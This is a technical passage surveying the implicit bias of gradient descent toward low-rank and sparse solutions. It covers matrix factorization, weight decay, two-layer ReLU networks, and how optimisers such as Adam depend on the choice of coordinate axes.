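*Gradient Descent for Deep Matrix Factorization* (Chou, Gieshoff and colleagues, 2021) extends this analysis from gradient flow to gradient descent with any number of factors. In one experiment, the target was a 200 by 200 matrix with three nonzero eigenvalues, 10, 5 and 1. The paper measures effective rank as the nuclear norm divided by the largest singular value, which differs from the entropy formula. The effective rank fell from 200 at the start to 1, then rose through plateaus at 1.5 and 1.6, and the paper's theorem predicted when the plateaus would occur. *Stability of Low-Rank Implicit Regularization in Perturbed Deep Matrix Factorization*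 (Wang and Chou, 2026) shows how far apart the eigenvalues must be to guarantee such a low-rank period, and proves that the period survives small errors in the target.

When the whole target matrix is known, training eventually reproduces it, whatever its rank, so the product has lower rank than the target only if training stops early. In matrix completion, where only some entries are known, the low rank can be permanent because the product may fit those entries before the later singular values have grown.

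### Greedy low-rank learning

In matrix completion, the directions are not known in advance, and each new one depends on what the product has already learned. Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, described the process as an algorithm, greedy low-rank learning. It builds a symmetric matrix UUᵀ as follows:

1. Start with the zero matrix and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to UUᵀ.
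2. Find the direction in which adding a small rank-one matrix would lower the loss fastest. This is the top eigenvector of minus the gradient.
3. Add a tiny column in that direction to U, which allows the rank to rise by one.
4. Run gradient descent on all columns of U until it comes to a halt.
5. Stop if no direction would lower the loss further. Otherwise compute the new gradient and return to step 2.

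Ordinary training resembles this algorithm because the gradient is nearly constant while U is tiny. Every direction then grows exponentially at a rate given by its eigenvalue, and the direction with the largest eigenvalue soon outgrows the rest. If U starts small enough, it is almost exactly rank one by the time it is large enough to affect the gradient. The same thing happens near each later stopping point, where the loss has a saddle.

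Li and colleagues proved that gradient flow from infinitely small initial values follows the first round of the greedy algorithm exactly, as long as the largest eigenvalue is unique. If the resulting rank-one matrix fits the data, training ends there. The proof for later rounds needs extra assumptions about how training approaches and leaves each saddle. In an experiment where they revealed 30% of the entries of a 20 by 20 matrix of rank three, the paths of gradient descent and the greedy algorithm grew closer as the initial values shrank. For three or more factors that start at a multiple of the identity, they proved a similar result for the early part of training, which depends much less on the size of the initial values.

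Greedy learning differs from minimising a norm because it adds a direction only when the current rank cannot fit the data. It therefore reaches a rank-one solution with very large entries even if a rank-two solution with small entries exists.

The algorithm doesn't always find the lowest rank either. Suppose we know only the diagonal entries of a symmetric 2 by 2 matrix, 2 and 1. The algorithm learns the direction of the 2 first, then the direction of the 1. It ends with zeros off the diagonal and a rank of two, although off-diagonal entries of √2 would fit the data with rank one. This happens because each round follows the steepest improvement at that point, which here never involves the off-diagonal entries.

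### A matrix whose norm goes to infinity

*Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (Razin and Cohen, 2020) presents a small matrix completion problem in which low rank and low norm conflict. The off-diagonal entries of a 2 by 2 matrix are 1, the lower right entry is 0, and the upper left entry, x, is missing. An exact solution has the rows (x, 1) and (1, 0).

This matrix has determinant −1 for every x, so its rank is always two and its singular values multiply to 1. Its nuclear norm is √(x² + 4), which is lowest at x = 0, where both singular values are 1. As x grows, the matrix gets closer to rank one. At x = 100, the singular values are about 100 and 0.01, and the effective rank is 1.001. Lowering the effective rank toward one therefore requires x, and with it the nuclear norm, to go to infinity.

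Razin and Cohen proved that, at any depth of two or more, gradient flow sends x to infinity as the loss goes to zero if the product starts with a positive determinant. The determinant keeps its sign because singular values slow down as they approach zero and never cross it. Training brings the off-diagonal entries close to 1 and the lower right entry, w, close to 0. The determinant is then about xw − 1, which stays positive only if x is larger than about 1/w. When w is 0.01, for example, x must be above about 100. As x grows without limit, so does every matrix norm.

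Under the usual symmetric distributions, a random initialization has a positive determinant with probability one half, and scaling it down does not change this probability. In experiments, gradient descent followed the predicted growth for a while and then deviated from it. Smaller step sizes, smaller initializations and greater depth all strengthened the effect.

This example does not strictly refute the nuclear-norm conjecture, which only concerns training that converges to a limit, so Razin and Cohen also proved a version with a nonzero lower right entry. If that entry is 0.01 and training starts from a matrix with a positive determinant, x ends at 100 or more, although x = 0.01 would fit equally well with a nuclear norm of only 2.

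Li and colleagues then refuted the conjecture with a counterexample. They used a symmetric 4 by 4 matrix with three known entries and their mirror images: a 1 in row 1, column 3, and 100s in row 1, column 4 and row 2, column 3. One exact solution has rank two and a nuclear norm of 400. Gradient flow from an infinitely small start ends at a rank-one solution with a nuclear norm of 20,002. This rank-one solution fills some missing entries with 10,000, although no known entry exceeds 100.

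### What remains of the conjecture

The conjecture is true for commuting measurements and in many problems with plenty of data. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that related recovery results hold when the measurements satisfy a restricted isometry property, meaning they roughly preserve the size of every low-rank matrix. But as Arora and colleagues point out, the solution with the least nuclear norm is then also the one with the lowest rank, so we cannot learn from these cases whether training favours low nuclear norm or low rank.

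Their experiments with few known entries were more informative. Products of matrices reached a lower effective rank than the solution with the least nuclear norm, but had a higher nuclear norm. The difference was larger at depth three than at depth two. Using a smaller initialization brought the depth-two result closer to the depth-three result, which did not change noticeably.

Razin and Cohen suggest that low rank describes the bias better than any norm does. They also found a tendency toward low rank in tensors (arrays with more than two indices). The tensor model corresponds to an unusual kind of nonlinear network, so the tendency is not confined to linear networks. But the example with the diagonal entries 2 and 1 shows that "lowest rank" is not exactly right. It is safest to say that training adds directions one at a time and stops when it fits the data.

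The low rank is also only approximate when training begins from starting values of practical size. Hou, Sra and Yurtsever (2025), in *Implicit Bias in Matrix Factorization and its Explicit Realization*, trained a full-size factor to recover a 100 by 100 matrix of rank three from 900 entries. After a million steps, the singular values beyond the third were small but not zero, and they were larger when training had started further from zero. The same method did much worse on real microscope data. The correct solution had rank one, but the learned solution's singular values fell off slowly and the reconstructed image was badly corrupted.

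### Weight decay on the factors

An explicit penalty can also lead to low-rank solutions. If W = UVᵀ and ‖U‖² is the sum of the squared entries of U, weight decay adds (λ/2)(‖U‖² + ‖V‖²) to the loss. This is an ordinary L2 penalty on the factors, but it favors a low-rank product, unlike an L2 penalty on W itself.

The case of single numbers shows why. If w = uv, then ½(u² + v²) is at least |w|, because the difference between them is ½(|u| − |v|)². They are equal when |u| = |v|. The smallest possible value of ½(u² + v²) is therefore |w|, so using it as a penalty on the factors amounts to an L1 penalty on w.

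For matrices, let W = PSQᵀ be the singular value decomposition, with the singular values on the diagonal of S. The proof has three steps:

1. The nuclear norm is the sum of the diagonal entries of PᵀWQ, which equals (PᵀU)(QᵀV)ᵀ. That sum is what we get by multiplying each entry of PᵀU by the matching entry of QᵀV and adding up the results.
2. The product of two numbers is at most half the sum of their squares. The nuclear norm is therefore at most ½(‖PᵀU‖² + ‖QᵀV‖²). Multiplying by Pᵀ or Qᵀ cannot increase a sum of squares, so the nuclear norm is also at most ½(‖U‖² + ‖V‖²).
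3. The factors U = P√S and V = Q√S have the product W, and half the sum of their squares is exactly the sum of the singular values.

The minimum of ½(‖U‖² + ‖V‖²) over all factors U and V with product W is therefore the nuclear norm of W. *Convex Optimization without Projection Steps* (2011) credits this identity to work from 2001 and 2004, and *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions* (2025) presents it as a matrix version of the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means.

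The identity concerns the best possible factors, but real training may start with others. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, proved that under gradient flow the gap between the two penalties vanishes exponentially fast, as long as the factors stay bounded. The loss changes UᵀU and VᵀV by the same amount, leaving their difference unchanged. Weight decay shrinks that difference in proportion to e⁻²λᵗ, and once it is zero, the penalty equals λ times the nuclear norm. The low-rank pressure therefore begins long before training converges. *Initialization and Regularization of Factorized Neural Layers* (2021) reports that the two penalties stayed nearly equal throughout the training of ResNet20, an image classifier whose layers had been split into factors.

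Kobayashi and colleagues studied the identity because attention layers, which move information between words in a language model, contain pairs of matrices that the model multiplies directly. A later section covers the ranks they measured in these layers.

### Implicit bias or weight decay?

The example with targets 10 and 1 separates the two causes. With weight decay of strength λ, the equation for a singular value at depth two becomes

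dσ/dt = 2σ(s − λ − σ).

A singular value with target s ends at s − λ if s is above λ, and shrinks to zero otherwise. Kobayashi and colleagues derived the same result for two-layer linear networks. They also showed that weight decay on a *single* matrix only divides every singular value by 1 + λ, which leaves the rank unchanged.

| Model | Weight decay | Time | Singular values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two factors | None | t = 1 | 10.00 and 0.007 |
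| Two factors | None | End of training | 10 and 1 |
| Two factors | λ = 2 | End of training | 8 and 0 |
| One matrix | λ = 2 | End of training | 3.33 and 0.33 |

Only the low rank in the first row is due to implicit bias, and it depends on a small initialization and stopping at the right time. The rank of one in the third row depends on neither, but the penalty that produces it also reduces the larger singular value from 10 to 8.

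Depth affects the two causes differently. In a product of L factors, each factor contributes σ to the power 1/L to a singular value σ of the product, so half the sum of squared weights is L/2 times the sum of σ²ᐟᴸ. At L = 2, one singular value of 10 has the same penalty as ten singular values of 1. At L = 4, the penalty is 6.3 for the single large value and 20 for the ten small ones. Balzano and colleagues conclude that weight decay shrinks small singular values more strongly in deeper products. Arora and colleagues proved that, without weight decay, training from an infinitely small start with commuting measurements minimises the nuclear norm at every depth, just as training diagonal networks minimises the L1 norm at every depth.

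In classification, gradient descent can act like weight decay even when the loss has no penalty. Balzano and colleagues review results for cross-entropy and similar losses. Once a linear network classifies every training example correctly, these losses keep falling as the weights grow, so the weights grow without limit. Their direction approaches a stationary point of the problem of classifying every example with a fixed margin using the smallest sum of squared weights. The identity then applies, and it favours products with a small nuclear norm. This is implicit bias in the strict sense, but it requires training far beyond perfect classification, and the stationary point may not be the best solution.

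The implicit bias also depends on the optimiser. Adam can lose the low-rank bias, as a later section discusses. *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026) argues that Muon, a newer optimiser, favours equal singular values.

A low-rank product does not imply low-rank factors. Balzano and colleagues describe a theorem about square factors that start as scaled rotations and learn a fully known target of rank r. Gradient descent changes at most 2r singular values individually in each factor. The others remain equal to each other and, without weight decay, stay close to their starting value if that value is small or the network is deep. Under these conditions, if the matrices are 30 by 30 and the target has rank three, at least 24 of the 30 singular values in each factor hardly change.

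Weight decay removes these leftovers by multiplying them by about 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the step size. With η = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, less than 1% of their initial size remains after 5,000 steps. In this model, the implicit bias makes the update to each factor low-rank. A factor that started at ordinary size becomes low-rank itself only if weight decay erases the rest of its starting values.

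## Why do two-layer nonlinear networks end up using few distinct neurons?

Linear models find sparse or low-rank solutions because they multiply trained numbers together. A two-layer nonlinear network also does this, since it multiplies each neuron's activation by an output weight. Its neurons' input weights can end up pointing in only a few distinct directions, so a network with 1,000 neurons may compute a function that five could.

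The nonlinearity makes training much harder to analyse. Some theorems only describe the solution with the smallest norm, whether or not training reaches it. Others describe training itself, but only for special data or infinitely wide networks.

### Weight decay is an L1 penalty on neurons

A ReLU neuron with input weights w and output weight a adds a · max(0, w·x) to the network's output. Multiplying w by a positive number c and dividing a by c leaves this function unchanged, but can change the penalty ½(a² + |w|²), where |w| is the length of w. For example, if a = 4 and |w| = 1, the penalty is ½(16 + 1) = 8.5. With c = 2, a and |w| both become 2 and the penalty falls to 4.

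That is the lowest possible value, because the penalty is always at least |a||w|, and rescaling keeps |a||w| at 4. The previous section used the same inequality for weight decay on two factors.

If we rescale each neuron to minimize its squared weights without changing the function it computes, half the network's sum of squared weights equals the sum of |a||w| over its neurons. The variation norm of a function is the smallest value of this sum over all two-layer networks, of any width, that compute the function. If we instead scale every neuron's input weights to length one, the sum is the L1 norm of the output weights. Fitting the data with the smallest sum of squared weights is therefore an L1 problem with a separate coordinate for each possible direction of the input weights.

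### One neuron per data point is enough

An L1 problem with infinitely many coordinates still has sparse solutions. Suppose a network fits n data points using more than n neurons, all with input weights of length one. We can then remove neurons without raising the norm:

1. Write each neuron's activations on the n data points as a vector with n entries. More than n such vectors are always linearly dependent, so there is a way to change the output weights together that leaves all n outputs as they were.
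2. Change the output weights in this way or in the opposite way. The L1 norm changes at a constant rate until some weight reaches zero, so at least one of the two options removes a neuron without raising the norm.
3. Repeat until n neurons are left.

Applying this to a least-norm solution gives another solution with the same norm and at most n neurons. Mathematicians call results of this kind representer theorems. The theorem guarantees only that such a solution exists. Other solutions with the same norm can have arbitrarily many neurons, as Nakhleh and Nowak (2025) note in *Global Minimizers of ℓᵖ-Regularized Objectives Yield the Sparsest ReLU Neural Networks*.

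One reason is that splitting a neuron into copies doesn't change the norm, which is the sum of |a||w| over all neurons. Four copies of a neuron with a = 1 and |w| = 1 compute the same function as one neuron with a = 4 and the same w, and the sum is 4 in both cases. A small norm therefore limits the number of distinct directions but not the number of neurons.

Neurons with different directions usually do incur a larger penalty. Take two neurons with output weights of 1 and input weights (3, 0) and (0, 4), and suppose they are active on exactly the same data points. Their combined penalty is 3 + 4 = 7. A single neuron with input weights (3, 4) and the same output weight gives the same outputs on all the data, with a penalty of only 5. This kind of merging is part of the argument in Boursier and Flammarion (2023), *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*. They also cite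 a theorem that, if the norm includes every weight, the least-norm solution has at most one distinct neuron for each set of data points that a neuron can be active on, and at most n + 1 in total.

### When the smallest norm gives the fewest neurons

A network can have at most n neurons without having as few as possible. This is easiest to see in a network with a single input x, where each neuron computes a · max(0, wx + b). The constant b is called the bias term and is unrelated to implicit bias. The network's graph is made of straight pieces, and each distinct neuron bends it at one point, x = −b/w. The theorems below also let the network add a straight line without penalty.

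Engineers often leave the bias terms out of weight decay. The norm is then the total change in slope. Suppose the data points are (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3). The slope has to rise from 0 to 2, so the norm is at least 2, and very different functions reach this minimum:

| Function between x = 1 and x = 2 | Bends | Norm without bias terms | Norm with bias terms | Sum of square roots of slope changes |
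|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bend at 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 3.606 | 1.41 |
| Bends at 1 and 2 | 2 | 2 | 3.650 | 2 |
| The parabola (x − 1)² | Infinitely many | 2 | 3.620 | Infinite |

Including the bias terms breaks the tie in favour of the single bend, because it multiplies each slope change by √(1 + t²), where t is the bend's position. The data fix the average position of the slope changes at 1.5, and because √(1 + t²) curves upwards, spreading the changes around that average increases their weighted sum.

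Boursier and Flammarion proved that the solution with the smallest norm is always unique when the norm includes the bias terms. It also has the fewest possible bends, unless the lines joining neighbouring data points keep turning the same way over six or more consecutive points. They found a counterexample with such a run, in which the solution with the smallest norm doesn't have the fewest neurons. For classification with one input, the result holds without this condition.

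Boursier and Flammarion also trained networks of 200 neurons with weight decay. The neurons gathered at two bends, the fewest that could fit the data, when the penalty included the bias terms, but the bends were scattered when it left them out. With small initial weights, however, both penalties gave few bends. They attribute this to an implicit bias that acts on bias terms and other weights alike.

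Changing the penalty can also break ties. Nakhleh and Nowak raise each neuron's penalty term to a power p between 0 and 1, then sum the results. The last column of the table shows this for p = ½. Splitting a bend now raises the penalty, because the square roots of two positive numbers add up to more than the square root of their sum. They proved that, for one input, minimizing this penalty with a small enough p gives the fewest possible neurons. For several inputs, it gives the fewest nonzero input weights and bias terms, with at most one active neuron per data point. How small p must be depends on the data, and there is no known efficient way to calculate it. These results concern the minimum of an explicit penalty, which gradient descent may not find.

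### Wide networks trained with the logistic loss

Gradient flow can also minimise the variation norm when the loss has no penalty. Chizat and Bach (2020) proved this for classification in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*. With labels of +1 and −1, a classifier's margin is the smallest value of label times output on the training data. As in the linear classifiers of the previous section, the weights grow without limit, but their proportions settle. The theorem shows that they give the classifier with the largest margin among all functions of variation norm one. Up to scale, this is the function with the smallest variation norm that achieves a fixed margin.

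The source of the L1 norm is easier to see in a simpler version, where the direction of each neuron's weights is fixed and we train only a common scale r for its input and output weights. Each neuron then contributes r² times a fixed function, so the model is a diagonal linear network whose inputs are the outputs of the fixed neurons. Gunasekar and others had already shown that such a model reaches the largest margin relative to the L1 norm, and Chizat and Bach added a convergence rate. In the full theorem, the directions also change, so training can search over all possible neurons.

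The full theorem has strong assumptions. The network must be infinitely wide, and its initial neurons must cover every direction. If the neurons all start at the same point, they stay together and usually miss the best solution. Chizat and Bach also assume that the proportions of the weights converge, which they leave unproven. The activation function has to be smooth, so the theorem covers the squared ReLU but not the ordinary ReLU, for which they have only a partial result. The theorem also gives no estimate of how long training takes or how many neurons are enough.

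Experiments with 1,000 ordinary ReLU neurons matched the theory well. For points in a plane, training both layers gave a boundary made of straight segments. Training only the output layer gave a smooth curve, because it minimises an L2 norm and so spreads the output weight over all the neurons. When the initial weights were very large, the network first approached the classifier of the lazy regime, and approached the one with the largest variation-norm margin only after much more training.

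### Neurons turn before they grow

No comparable theorem exists for squared-error regression, so researchers have had to analyze training from the start. The clearest finding is early alignment, which *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features* (2018) first described. When the initial weights are tiny, neurons turn towards a few directions long before they are large enough to affect the output.

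Under gradient flow, a neuron obeys

dw/dt = aD and da/dt = w·D,

where D is the sum, over the data points that activate the neuron, of the error (target minus output) times x, divided by the number of data points. If a and w both start at about the size λ, the direction of w changes at a speed that does not depend on λ. Their sizes grow exponentially, so they need a time proportional to ln(1/λ) to reach ordinary size. A small enough λ therefore leaves time for almost all the turning to happen while the network's output is still close to zero. During this phase, D depends only on the data and on which points activate the neuron.

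Take two data points, (1, 0) with target 1 and (0, 1) with target 2. Neurons with positive output weights behave as follows:

| Points that activate the neuron at the start | D | Direction it turns to | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | (0.5, 1) | (0.45, 0.89) | 1.12 |
| Only the second | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Only the first | (0.5, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.5 |
| Neither | (0, 0) | It never moves | 0 |

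Neurons with negative output weights turn away from the data until neither point activates them. So however many neurons the network has, only three directions can matter. The neurons that both points activate grow fastest, and if λ is small enough, they fit both targets while the others are still negligible. The final network is equivalent to one neuron with a variation norm of √5, or about 2.24, compared with 3 for two separate neurons.

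*Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) proved that early alignment happens for general data and for both squared error and the logistic loss. Its bound on λ does not depend on the network's width. The paper calls the directions that neurons can align with extremal vectors. There is at most one for each activation pattern (a combination of data points that a neuron can be active on), and usually far fewer. Most earlier studies that followed training to the end had found one or two extremal vectors in their examples, and one had found four. The theorem excludes neurons that start out pointing almost exactly the wrong way, since these can turn arbitrarily slowly.

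### Orthogonal data

The theorem on early alignment covers only the first phase of training. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (Town, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) describes all of training for inputs that are orthogonal to each other. In the limit of tiny initial weights, the loss stays flat for long periods, then drops suddenly. At each drop, one neuron becomes active and fits all the remaining points that activate it and whose targets share the sign of its output weight.

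Neurons become active in an order set by the same kind of rule as in a diagonal network. Each neuron has a score that starts at −1 and rises at a rate equal to the length of D, and the neuron becomes active when its score reaches zero. After each drop in the loss, the other neurons turn away from the points the network has just fitted, and their scores rise more slowly.

In the example with two data points, some neurons were active on both, but this becomes very unlikely with more data. If 32 of 64 data points have positive targets, a random neuron is active on all 32 with a probability of about one in four billion. A network of realistic width has no such neuron, so it needs several to fit those points. Town and colleagues show that each new neuron fits roughly half of the remaining points, so the number of neurons in use grows only logarithmically with the number of data points.

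The resulting norm is not much higher than the minimum. If all 32 positive targets are 1, the smallest variation norm that fits them is √32, or about 5.7, while neurons that fit 16, 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1 of the points have a total of 12.2. Town and colleagues proved that for targets of similar size, the ratio of the resulting norm to the minimum stays below a constant however many data points there are. Earlier work had shown that reaching the exact minimum takes a width of about 2ⁿ for n data points.

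Real data are never exactly orthogonal, but random vectors in very high dimensions come close. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied such data in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, using models with one or two ReLU neurons and ordinary gradient descent steps. Training ended close to, but not exactly at, the solution with the smallest L2 norm. If all input coordinates vary equally, the distance from that solution is proportional to √(n/d), where n is the number of examples and d is the number of input dimensions. The theorem requires d to be larger than a constant times n², which for 1,000 examples means at least a million dimensions.

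### When the network stays too simple to fit the data

Early alignment can also prevent a network from fitting its training data. Neurons that point the same way act as a single neuron. To fit the data in more detail, the network would need neurons that are active on other sets of points, and after alignment it may have none left. Boursier and Flammarion constructed a simple dataset on which gradient flow from small initial weights does not converge to zero loss, even with infinitely many neurons.

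This can improve predictions when the data are noisy. In *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Boursier and Flammarion (2025) analysed targets that are a linear function of the input plus random noise. They proved that, with enough data, a network of any width ends up close to ordinary least squares, the best linear fit to the training data. Its neurons form two groups that point in nearly opposite directions, because a linear function is the difference of two ReLUs. The network never fits the noise, although some setting of its weights would.

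The amount of data matters because D is an average over the training points. With few points, noise in the average creates many extremal vectors, and the neurons end up in many groups. With more data, the average approaches its expected value, and for a linear target only two directions remain. The optimization threshold is the number of examples above which the network stops fitting its training data. The proof requires on the order of d³ log d examples, where d is the input dimension.

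In experiments with 10,000 neurons and five input dimensions, the threshold was about 3,000 examples. With 500 examples, the network fitted the data perfectly, and 69% of its neurons had a cosine similarity below 0.9 (in absolute value) with the least-squares direction. With 5,000 examples, 91% of the neurons lined up with that direction, and the network no longer fitted the noise.

The theorem assumes inputs that are never close to perpendicular to the true linear function. This assumption is artificial, but the experiments did not impose it. Boursier and Flammarion also saw similar behaviour with a more complex target, with the Adam optimiser and with GeLU, a smooth variant of the ReLU. The GeLU result is a little surprising because their explanation depends on the ReLU's sharp corner. Other researchers have proposed that large step sizes keep networks from fitting all their data, but Boursier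 and Flammarion still saw the effect with very small steps, so step size cannot be the only cause.

### Width collapse under noisy training

Most proofs that follow training to the end need special data. Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar (2026), in *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks*, avoid this requirement by assuming an infinitely wide network, weight decay, and random noise in every training step. Training then eventually settles into a fixed distribution over neurons. As the noise goes to zero, the input weights in that distribution line up along finitely many directions. They call this effective width collapse, and it happens for any positive amount of weight decay.

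The number of directions is at most 2P − 1, where P is the number of ways a flat boundary can split the training inputs into two groups, including the split that leaves one group empty. Ten points in general position in a plane allow 46 splits, so the bound is 91. No two final directions have the same activation pattern on the training data. In an experiment with 1,000 neurons and two inputs, the neurons gathered along a few directions, apart from some that shrank to almost nothing.

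Liang and colleagues describe the solution that training selects, whereas the representer theorem only shows that a sparse solution exists. But their result takes the noise to zero only after taking the network's width and training time to infinity, and it assumes that the distribution converges. Weight decay itself also pushes neurons with the same activation pattern to merge, so the collapse is not purely an implicit bias.

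### Are the bounds useful for language models?

Large language models train on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), while each MLP layer typically has thousands or tens of thousands of neurons. A theorem that allows one neuron per data point therefore allows every neuron in the layer to be different. The layer also has thousands of outputs instead of one. Fitting n points with k outputs each imposes nk conditions, so the counting argument then allows up to nk neurons.

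The bound for width collapse is even looser. For 1,000 ten-dimensional inputs, 2P − 1 can be as large as 5 × 10²³. The logarithmic growth found for orthogonal data would be much more useful, since the base-2 logarithm of a trillion is only about 40. But that theorem cannot apply to a trillion inputs in 4,096 dimensions, because at most 4,096 of them can be orthogonal.

The optimization threshold is the only one of these results that becomes stronger with more data. In the five-dimensional experiment, the threshold was about 15 times d³ ln d. For 4,096 input dimensions, d³ ln d is about 6 × 10¹¹, so the same factor would give a threshold of roughly nine trillion examples. This extrapolation is very rough, but the result is similar to the size of the datasets used to train large language models.

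Above the threshold, the number of directions depends on how complicated the target is. It is two for a linear target, and Boursier and Flammarion conjecture that it stays small for any target that a small network can compute. Predicting text is far more complicated and could easily require more directions than a layer has neurons. In that case, every neuron could stay in use even if training favours as few distinct neurons as possible. Even if a layer used few distinct neurons, all of them could be active on every input, and none of these theorems implies that they would be interpretable.

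## Does the bias depend on the coordinates and the optimiser?

A diagonal network's bias toward a small L1 norm depends on the axes along which it forms its products. In the running example, the data require 2a + b = 2. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the new coordinates are p = (a + b)/√2 and q = (b − a)/√2, and the requirement becomes 3p − q = 2√2. A diagonal network that builds p and q from products ends near the solution with the least L1 norm in p and q. That solution is p = 0.943 and q = 0, because a unit of p changes the output three times as much as a unit of q. In the original coordinates this is (0.667, 0.667), whereas the network on the original axes ended near (1, 0).

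Both networks can represent the same models, and both fit the same data from a start close to zero. With two weights and one data vector, here (2, 1), a diagonal network ends on the axis closest in direction to that vector. If an axis pointed along (2, 1), the network would end at (0.8, 0.4). Plain gradient descent ends there whichever axes we use, because rotation leaves the L2 norm unchanged.

"Sparse" in these theorems therefore means sparse along axes that the model's designer chose. Before applying the theorems to features in a large network, we need to know which axes, if any, the network has built in.

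### Gradient descent treats all input axes alike

In a fully connected layer, every neuron has a weight for every input. Suppose we rotate all the inputs of a network whose first layer is fully connected, and rotate each first-layer neuron's starting weights w in the same way. The product w·x is unchanged for every example x, so the network's outputs are too. For each example, the gradient for w is x times a number that depends on x only through such products, so the gradient rotates too. The first-layer weights after one step of gradient descent are therefore a rotated copy of what they would have been, and the same is true after every later step.

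Networks usually start from random Gaussian weights, which are equally likely to point in any direction, so rotating them at the start does not change their distribution. A network trained on rotated data then makes the same predictions on rotated inputs, with the same probabilities, as a network trained on the original data makes on the original inputs. This property is called rotation equivariance.

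A network with this property cannot favour solutions that use few inputs. If the target depends on a single input, rotating the data makes it depend on a mixture of all of them, and gradient descent learns both targets equally well. Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, proved that any such algorithm needs a number of examples at least proportional to n on some problem with one relevant input out of n. For logistic regression with an L1 penalty, the number needed grows only logarithmically with n. In an experiment with one relevant input out of 1,000 and 100 training examples, logistic regression predicted well with an L1 penalty but close to chance with an L2 penalty.

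In Ng's theorem, the hard problem can differ between algorithms. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, found that one task, deciding which half of the input has the larger sum of squares, is hard for every rotation-equivariant algorithm. With d input coordinates, these algorithms need on the order of d² examples. A convolutional network, which applies the same few weights at every position, can learn the task from a number of examples that doesn't depend on d.

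Diagonal networks are not rotation-equivariant, and they can do much better on sparse targets. Warmuth, Kotłowski and Amid (2020), in *A case where a spindly two-layer linear network whips any neural network*, studied a problem in which every input is zero or one and the label equals one of the inputs. With d = 1,024 inputs and k = 512 examples, any network with a fully connected, randomly rotated first layer has an expected squared error of at least 0.125, half the error from always answering ½. For a diagonal network, the upper bound on the error is of the order of (log d)/k, or about 0.014.

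These lower bounds become empty once there are as many examples as inputs. Warmuth, Kotłowski and colleagues (2024), in *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets*, showed that noise keeps the handicap alive. When the label is one input plus noise of variance σ², and there are m examples per input dimension, the error of a rotation-invariant learner is at least

(1 − 1/d) · σ²/(σ² + m).

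With σ² = 1, m = 10 and many inputs, this is about 0.09. Ordinary least squares achieves 0.1, so no rotation-invariant method can improve on it much. A diagonal network passes very close to the sparse target before it starts to fit the noise, so it can do much better if training stops at the right time.

Equivariance only rules out a preference for certain axes that comes from the algorithm. The data can still favour some axes, and a fully connected network can learn that only one input matters if it sees enough examples. But the few distinct neurons of the previous section need not have sparse input weights. The variation norm measures each neuron's input weights by their ordinary length, which stays the same when the inputs are rotated. In the example with two data points, the network learned one effective neuron, which used both inputs.

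### Which axes are special in a transformer?

In an MLP layer, the neuron axes are special because the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1). Rotating the neurons therefore changes what the layer computes, and adjusting the surrounding weights generally cannot compensate.

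This makes the neuron basis a natural place to look for features, but it doesn't prove that features align with it. In superposition, for example, features cannot all have their own axis. A later section covers the evidence on single neurons in language models.

Each transformer layer reads from and adds to a running vector, the residual stream, through matrices. If we rotate the stream and adjust all these matrices to match, the model computes the same function, except where a normalisation layer rescales coordinates individually. Without such rescaling, gradient descent from Gaussian weights is no more likely to place features along the stream's coordinates than along any other directions.

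Most language models, however, are trained with Adam rather than plain gradient descent. For each weight separately, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient and divides it by the gradient's recent typical size. Li, Zhang and Arora point out that Adam is affected by rotating the inputs, but not by reordering them or flipping their signs.

An optimiser can break the symmetry without preferring sparse solutions. In the example 2a + b = 2, every gradient is a multiple of (2, 1). Adam's division cancels the factor of two, so a and b take equal steps and training from zero ends at (0.667, 0.667). On the rotated axes, p and q take steps of equal size in opposite directions, and training ends at p = 0.707 and q = −0.707. This is (1, 0) in the original coordinates.

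| Training method | Endpoint on the original axes | Endpoint on axes rotated by 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | (0.8, 0.4) | (0.8, 0.4) |
| Diagonal network, small start | (1, 0) | (0.667, 0.667) |
| Plain linear model with Adam | (0.667, 0.667) | (1, 0) |

Adam's bias depends on the axes as much as a diagonal network's does, but Adam favours entries of equal size along its own axes rather than sparse solutions. Warmuth and colleagues found the same tendency in noisy regression with a sparse target, where Adam and the related optimiser Adagrad curved away from the sparse solution and fitted the noise before the signal.

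The axes also affect how quickly Adam trains large models. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, rotated each gradient, computed Adam's update in the rotated coordinates, and rotated the update back. Random rotations of the whole parameter space slowed training by 16% for GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, and by 96% for a small image transformer. They hardly slowed training for ResNet-50, a convolutional image classifier.

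Rotations that mixed only the weights leading into the same unit did not slow training in any of these models, so most of the benefit seems to come from not mixing the weights of different units. The usual axes are not the best ones for Adam, since GPT-2 trained faster in coordinates derived from the singular vectors of its gradients. These experiments did not measure the position of features, so they show only that Adam's training speed depends on the choice of axes.

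### A symmetry inside factored models

A product of matrices has a further set of axes, and the choice of these axes doesn't affect the output. In a model W = UVᵀ, multiplying both factors by the same rotation Q leaves W unchanged, because (UQ)(VQ)ᵀ = UQQᵀVᵀ = UVᵀ. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, asked which optimisers respect this symmetry, meaning that they produce the same W whether they start from (U, V) or (UQ, VQ).

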